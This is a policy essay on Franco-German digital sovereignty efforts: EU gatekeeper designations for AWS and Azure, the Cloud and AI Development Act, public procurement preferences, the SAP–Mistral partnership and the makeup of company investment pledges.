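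The Commission needed an investigation because of how the DMA counts users. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by passing numerical thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. This works for an app store or a social network, but less well for cloud services. If someone buys shoes from an online shop that runs on Amazon's servers, the shop is the cloud customer, and the buyer may not know that AWS is involved. The DMA therefore lets the Commission designate a company that misses the thresholds if an investigation finds it is an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

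On 25 June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers. They missed the usual thresholds but were the largest and second-largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The headline was premature because a preliminary view imposes no duties and the companies can still contest it. By 2 October there was a draft decision, and the Commission planned to designate both services in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

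Gatekeeper status would let the Commission enforce stricter rules, such as requiring companies to unbundle their services and make them work with those of competitors (Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*). Suppose a hospital runs its patient database on Azure and wants to move its backups to the French provider OVHcloud. Today the backup tool may work properly only with Microsoft's storage. An interoperability rule would require Microsoft to let Azure connect with OVHcloud, so the hospital could move one part at a time.

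A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply, so a company designated in November 2026 would have until about May 2027. After that, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

The investigation into the DMA itself may matter more in the long run. Many of the DMA's current duties, such as those on pre-installed apps and the ranking of search results, have little to do with renting servers. If the Commission designates AWS and Azure without changing the duties, the effect could be modest.

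Blankertz considers applying the DMA to the cloud and adapting it for that purpose a sensible first step, but she doubts that even an updated DMA could reverse market concentration on its own. She finds the DMA narrow and inflexible compared with the EU treaties' general ban on abuse of a dominant position. She suggests exploring further regulation or structural separation, which could mean forcing a company to split its cloud business from its other businesses.

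Her doubt seems justified, because European providers have such a small share of the market. Making it easier to leave a hyperscaler helps only if customers want to go somewhere else, and some who leave AWS will choose Google, which is not under investigation. But the treaty ban is a less obvious remedy than she implies. The Commission would have to prove that a particular company is dominant, which is difficult when three large companies share the market, and such cases often take many years. Structural separation would go further, but neither France nor Germany asked for it, and it would probably provoke Washington far more than the DMA cases have.

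Even if the Digital Markets Act (DMA) worked very well, it would not prevent extraterritorial access to data. A hospital that could easily leave Microsoft but chose to stay would still have a supplier that must obey American orders.

### Sensitive data and the Cloud and AI Development Act

France and Germany also asked for strict standards to shield sensitive information from extraterritorial laws, according to Africa News Agency's *Berlin Digital Summit*. TRT World reported that Macron warned in Berlin of the "extraterritorial enforcement of foreign laws" if Europe kept storing sensitive information on non-European platforms.

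The day before the summit, the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, agreed to cooperate closely on security criteria for the cloud, although the two agencies cannot bind the other 25 member states. ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, said this cooperation included addressing the risks of extraterritorial law "hand in hand" (heise online's *German-French Digital Summit*).

The main legislative route is CADA, which the Commission proposed in June 2026 in a package with a new law on chips, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector. CADA is meant to support research and help triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. To address sovereignty, it would set four levels for cloud and AI services in the public sector. Providers would qualify for a level by meeting criteria on, among other things, the location of their infrastructure,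 control of their software supply chain and cybersecurity (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*).

Graded levels fit the joint paper's rule that requirements should rise with risk. If each level had fixed minimum requirements, a hyperscaler also could not use the paper's offsetting rule to reach the top level by creating jobs in Munich.

It is less clear whether CADA gives France and Germany what they asked for. Virkkunen said the aim was to ensure that "our most critical, sensitive data is stored in Europe". That is a weaker goal than theirs, because the CLOUD Act applies wherever the data are stored. The criterion on the location of infrastructure falls short for the same reason. Good cybersecurity keeps out hackers but does not stop a provider from handing over data when it receives a valid order. Control of the software supply chain is more useful,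 mainly against the risk that a foreign supplier stops its updates or shuts down a service.

The framework would meet the request only if its upper levels also excluded providers that a foreign government can order to hand over data. The joint paper's criterion on the seat of the top holding company would exclude most of them if the exception for trusted partners stayed narrow. Authorities would also have to be required to use those levels for their most sensitive data, because a voluntary label would inform buyers but not protect the data.

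Encryption could partly protect data from foreign warrants without excluding any supplier. If a city encrypts its files and keeps the only key, an American provider that receives a warrant can hand over only unreadable data. Bitkom wants "effective technical protective measures" alongside open standards and the ability to use several clouds. Encryption works well for storage but less well when the provider has to process the data, for example to search a million tax files, because ordinary software needs to read them unencrypted. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still too slow or limited for many tasks.

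Another gap is that the framework covers only the public sector. A private hospital or bank may hold data as sensitive as any ministry's, but the levels would not require it to do anything.

None of this is law yet. In mid-July 2026, the Franco-German Ministerial Council still described the EU negotiations on the package as "upcoming", and said that the two countries would work together in them. A deadline in August 2026 pressed legislators to act quickly on the AI delay. CADA has no such deadline, and governments will have to decide which foreign suppliers they are willing to turn away, a question that the declaration avoided.

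### No agreement on a digital tax

The joint requests did not include a tax on large digital companies. France has taxed the revenue of such companies since 2019. Germany has no equivalent, although the coalition agreement of Merz's government provides for a "platform levy". Merz said in Berlin that the government was still discussing whether this should be a tax or another kind of charge, and what it should apply to. He said the question of possible American reactions would arise only after that discussion.

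This order is hard to believe, because Trump's tariff threat in August had already made the American reaction a concern. EU tax laws also need the consent of all 27 governments, so even a Franco-German agreement would not have been enough for a European tax.

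## Public purchasing, AI and the €12 billion of company investment

Governments can change what they buy without waiting for new EU laws. Merz said in Berlin that the state should become an "anchor customer", a buyer whose large and steady orders let a supplier grow. According to heise online, he said the state already does this in defence and wanted it to do the same elsewhere.

Suppose a European company with 50 developers sells office software. If the state orders 100,000 licences at €100 a year, the company can count on €10 million a year, enough to hire perhaps another 100 developers. The product improves, and private customers become easier to win. A grant of €10 million would pay for the same developers, but it wouldn't show that anyone wants to use the software.

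### How strongly to prefer European products

Merz was cautious about "Buy European" clauses in public contracts but did not reject them, and he favoured joint purchases by several countries. He said companies should consider who holds the "master key" to the software they buy, but that the state can't really dictate their choice.

Macron went further, calling for buyers to choose the European product wherever one exists. He saw this partly as a matter of loyalty, and argued that Europe's rivals already do the same. AFP quotes him as saying that the Chinese have "a Chinese exclusivity" and the Americans "a very strong American preference".

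A ministry that needs a video-conferencing system might have to choose between an American product for €1 million and a slightly clumsier French one for €1.2 million. Under Merz's approach it could buy either, though it would probably have to justify spending the extra €200,000, while under Macron's it would buy the French one. Merz had said that sovereignty has costs, but neither leader said how much more an authority should pay for a European product, or how much worse the product must be before the authority can turn it down.

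EU purchasing law and trade agreements also limit how far an authority can favour a bidder because of its origin. Without legal changes, Macron's rule is therefore mostly an appeal. Authorities can already ask for open interfaces or a workable exit plan, but an American company can offer those too.

Blankertz considered the preference for European suppliers one of the summit's more concrete ambitions and noted that a cross-party alliance in the European Parliament shared it. Some companies wanted the two governments to go further. Jan Oetjen, who runs the Berlin hardware maker Fritz, urged them to act "uncompromisingly and, if necessary, alone", according to heise online.

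### Sovereign workplaces and digital commons

Merz's most specific purchasing promise was to provide "sovereign digital workplaces" in the federal administration within three years, by about November 2028. A digital workplace here means the software civil servants use all day, such as email, document and video call programs.

The promise has a deadline, but Merz left open whether the government would phase out Microsoft Office or merely introduce alternatives. A civil servant who uses Microsoft's programs through Delos Cloud might therefore count as having a sovereign workplace, and much of the federal government's spending on Microsoft licences could continue. The promise also does not cover the states and municipalities, which employ far more people than the federal government.

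The obvious alternative is the open-source openDesk, which comes from ZenDiS, a federally owned company. Merz said that parts of the Chancellery already use it, and he called its close relationship with France's La Suite numérique a good example of cooperation. The two governments can reuse each other's code, so if French programmers fix an error in a shared text editor, German ministries can use the fix for free. No supplier can withdraw the software, because each state can keep running its own copy. But somebody has to keep paying for maintenance, even though everyone may use the result for free.

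The summit's panel on digital commons discussed the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) for Digital Commons, a joint body through which member states can develop and run shared software. Several open-source associations had signed a "declaration of digital independence" before the summit. Blankertz points out that neither Merz nor Macron mentioned these initiatives in their closing speeches. She calls a promotional video about a European text editor the most tangible outcome of the Franco-German collaboration, and says most citizens might find the editor more immediately useful than a frontier AI model.

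### The partnership with SAP and Mistral

The two governments also announced that they intended to form a partnership with SAP and Mistral, a French developer of AI models. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025) sets out four pillars:

- a sovereign version of ERP software, the system in which an organisation keeps its accounts, orders and staff records, with AI built in;
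- automation of financial work, such as sorting invoices and carrying out audit checks;
- AI agents that help civil servants with decisions, drafting and budgets, and help citizens with forms and with finding out what they are eligible for;
- joint laboratories and training, including work on making the AI's results explainable and traceable.

The third pillar carries more risk than the second. An accountant can correct an invoice that AI files under the wrong heading, but if an agent wrongly tells a parent they are ineligible for a benefit, the parent may never apply and the authority may never learn of the mistake.

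A board chaired by ministers from both countries is meant to steer the partnership. The governments and companies planned to settle the scope, governance and financing in a binding framework agreement, to be signed by mid-2026. Selected uses would then reach administrations between 2026 and 2030.

The two companies also have a commercial alliance, which does not depend on the governments' agreement. SAP offers Mistral's models and its assistant, Le Chat, through its own platform, so that customers can use them without giving up control of their data. The alliance serves public services and regulated industries first, starting in Germany. It extends a 2024 service that let SAP's customers use AI models on SAP's servers.

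In a BMDS press release in June 2026, Le Hénanff said the partnership's first use cases showed that sovereign European AI could meet the needs of administrations and companies, but she did not name any of the use cases. The release is evidence of some early use, but not of a binding contract, because it does not mention the framework agreement that was due at about that time.

The joint announcement specifies no order volume and contains no promise to stop using any American product, so it does not yet make either state an anchor customer. Blankertz describes a stronger commitment, writing that both governments pledged to adopt the partnership's products over those of the American technology giants.

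Authorities also risk replacing one dependence with another. An authority that keeps its accounts with SAP and then adds SAP's AI agents for its invoices and budgets will find SAP harder to leave. It would be less exposed to foreign court orders than with an American supplier, but no freer to switch. The governments say the partnership is open to other European providers. That would help most if an authority could replace one part, such as the invoice checker, without replacing the rest.

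### The promise on frontier AI

France and Germany also said they wanted "a world-leading environment" in which companies and public bodies would develop frontier AI together in Europe. Because this is a promise about conditions, it would be hard to tell when they had kept it. A year later, Merz still said that developing European technology that could compete with the American models was a goal.

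Blankertz objects to the goal itself. She thinks talk of frontier AI copies an American strategy that treats AI as a cold war with one winner, whereas China has been developing more open models that spread widely. She argues that if Europe joins this "imaginary" race, it will be following a research agenda that Big Tech helps to set, and will strengthen Big Tech's position.

She has a point about open models. A German machine builder that wants AI to read maintenance reports may not need the world's best model, and a model it has downloaded will keep working whatever a foreign government decides. But the race has looked less imaginary since Anthropic suspended its two newest models in June 2026. For work that needs the most capable AI, neither a clearly weaker open model nor a useful text editor solves the problem.

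### What the €12 billion consists of

Merz thanked companies for pledging more than €12 billion during the summit. According to AFP, he gave no further details, and the German government does not break down the sum in its own account. The known announcements add up to close to that amount.

| Announcement | Amount | Period | How new it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Digits' data centre in Lübbenau | €11 billion | First phase due by the end of 2027 | Building work began before the summit |
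| 18 AI partnerships | About €1 billion | Unclear | Some extend existing partnerships |
| Nextcloud's office software | €250 million | Five years | Includes some spending at existing levels |

Together these come to €12.25 billion, or about €12 billion if the second row already includes Nextcloud. Either total would fit Merz's figure. Without the Lübbenau data centre, the known items reach €1.25 billion at most, and almost €11 billion would have to come from projects that neither Merz nor the government has identified. Merz's figure therefore very probably includes the data centre, which would make up about nine tenths of it.

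The summit can't have caused that investment, and it was generous to count the project as a pledge made "during the summit". Schwarz Digits, the digital division of the group that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, held the ground-breaking ceremony on 17 November, the day before the summit. Schwarz Digits' *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025) reports that demolition and clearance of the site, a former power station, had already produced more than 20,000 cubic metres of concrete and stone for recycling. Wildberger attended the ceremony and called it a good start to a week about technological independence.

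The data centre is the largest single investment in the company's history. It will start with a connected load of about 200 megawatts and could eventually hold up to 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. STACKIT, the group's cloud provider, will operate it. According to The Local's *'Digital sovereignty'* (2025), the plan has six modules, each the size of four football fields, and three should be running by the end of 2027. At the time of the ceremony, the site had only a few concrete columns and some cranes.

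The data centre's first 200 megawatts would add a little over 1% to Europe's 2024 data-centre capacity, based on Bitkom's figures. Bitkom expects the United States to add the equivalent of 235 such data centres by 2030. Barbara Engels, a researcher at the German Economic Institute in Cologne, called the project "a step in the right direction" but said that Germany was still far behind. She also doubted whether the country could produce enough renewable energy for such centres.

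Lübbenau increases control more than capacity, because STACKIT has a German parent company. STACKIT's software is also based on open source, which should make it easier for customers to switch providers.

The €1 billion figure for the 18 partnerships comes from the EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group that the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg launched in February 2025. Kerkmann and Bomke describe several of the deals. Mercedes uses image models from the German start-up Black Forest Labs for marketing and design, the insurer Allianz wants Parloa's AI agents to handle customer enquiries, and the defence company Helsing is extending its work with Mistral to military AI.

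Many of these deals make a large European company the customer of a European start-up, a private version of Merz's anchor customer. That could help the start-up as much as an investment would, because it brings income and a well-known reference. But the orders can be less exclusive than they sound. Allianz, for example, already had 90 AI bots from Parloa's competitor Cognigy and had reportedly just extended that contract.

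Nextcloud's €250 million investment averages €50 million a year. The company was already investing "tens of millions" a year in research and development, so the increase may be modest. The federal government pays Microsoft about ten times that €50 million each year, so moving a fairly small part of that spending to openDesk and similar products could matter a lot to companies of Nextcloud's size.

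### American chips and American investors

Blankertz argues more broadly that customers can depend on Big Tech even when their contracts are with other companies, because Big Tech sells the chips, invests in promising companies and buys up others. A few days before the summit, the German government celebrated Google's plan to invest €5.5 billion in German data centres. She expected much of that money to go to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

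Something similar probably applies to Lübbenau. At a rough price of €30,000 each, 100,000 GPUs would cost €3 billion, most of which would probably go to Nvidia. If the €11 billion budget covers the chips, they would account for more than a quarter of it.

Chips and cloud services create different risks. If Washington banned exports of AI chips to Germany tomorrow, the GPUs already in Lübbenau would keep running, and the main damage would be that Schwarz could not expand or replace them. A ban on American cloud services could stop them the same day. For a government worried about a sudden shutdown, who operates its cloud is therefore a more urgent concern than who made the chips.

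Investments of the kind that worry Blankertz were announced at the government's "Invest in Germany" summit in Berlin on 19 and 20 October 2026. Nvidia said it would take stakes in four German start-ups, including the robotics company Agile Robots, according to *Companies agree to invest 230 billion euros in Germany* (2026). The start-ups need capital, and a stake does not give Nvidia control. The more likely danger is that they build their products around Nvidia's chips and software and can't easily switch later.

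Merz announced total investments of about €230 billion at that summit, including projects that companies had already announced. Amazon plans to invest more than €16 billion in Germany in 2027, more than the entire sum from the sovereignty summit. Merz also mentioned projects by Microsoft and the Schwarz Group, so Lübbenau may well have been counted in both totals.

The digital rights campaigner Markus Beckedahl declares in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf* (2026) that the government has given up on digital sovereignty. He considers Amazon's pledge deceptive because the company has spent almost as much in Germany each year anyway. *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), a longer analysis he wrote with Joris Kanowski, repeats the point and recounts how Merz asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage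 how Germany should regulate AI.

The suspicion about Amazon is reasonable, because part of its €16 billion will pay for logistics. Neither text gives Amazon's earlier spending, so readers can't check how much of the sum is new. The same question applies to the €12 billion, most of which was already planned before Merz thanked companies for it.

Beckedahl is less convincing when he describes a €300 million agreement between the government and Nvidia as a gift for graphics cards, because he says in his analysis with Kanowski, published the same day, that the details are not yet known. The money could subsidise German companies that rent computing power from the AI cloud run by Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom. The government has said that the cooperation should let companies train industrial AI with their own data. If the money does subsidise that cloud, it will both help German industry to use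 AI and strengthen Nvidia.

Beckedahl and Kanowski also write that nothing has happened since the summit, or even that the opposite of what it promised has happened. This goes too far, since the Commission has moved against Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, as France and Germany wanted. But they are right that the government had greatly changed whom it chose to celebrate in eleven months.

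The government answers that sovereignty never meant closing the market. In the joint paper, France and Germany call open markets and cooperation with trusted partners "essential pillars" of digital sovereignty, and the German government says it wants domestic suppliers to compete on an equal footing, not self-sufficiency. This is a sound argument against keeping Nvidia out, but Beckedahl and Kanowski don't propose that. They accept that little works without Nvidia at present, and ask the government to fund alternatives, diversify its supply chains and enforce existing competition law.

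A state can also keep its markets open and still prefer European products for its own offices. Amazon can build data centres in Germany without any ministry having to rent space in them. The October pledges therefore don't show that Merz has abandoned the idea of the state as anchor customer. His government's purchases will be better evidence, and the first clear test will be the workplaces due by late 2028.

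### Merz's speech a year later

On 2 November 2026, at the government's next Digital Summit, Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question". *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted Germany to develop and operate its own technology across the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, and admitted that this would take an enormous effort. Germany aims to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030. Merz named France and Canada as partners.

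This is more ambitious than his "where achievable" of the year before, but less plausible. The Ifo economics institute found that Germany was still not ready to benefit fully from AI because of its small high-tech sector, weak digital public services, shortage of skilled workers and reliance on paper. With these weaknesses, Germany is unlikely to make its own leading AI chips soon.

For now, the government wants German companies to use the best foreign models to stay competitive while Germany develops its own. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, objects that the government is spending only a fraction of what American companies invest in AI. He also reports that the government's AI task force thinks at most 18 months remain to set the course, which gives it until about May 2028.

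Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) welcomes Merz's statement that AI is a matter of social policy, but finds little substance behind it. Critical voices were again scarce at the event, and the measures from 2025, such as the EU AI Champions Initiative, mainly served economic policy. The paper, by Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain, says that little progress followed Merz and Macron's promise of a new start. It argues that German governments have followed the same double strategy for decades while dependence on American companies kept growing.

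That history is a good reason for doubt, but it does not show that using American models in the meantime is wrong. A German carmaker that gave them up today could fall behind competitors that kept them, and Ehbauer and Kolain do not say what it should use instead. Their criticism is stronger against the plan to switch to European models later. If Germany wants companies to make that switch, it has to pay for much of the development now, and ministries have to buy the early versions while American models are still better.
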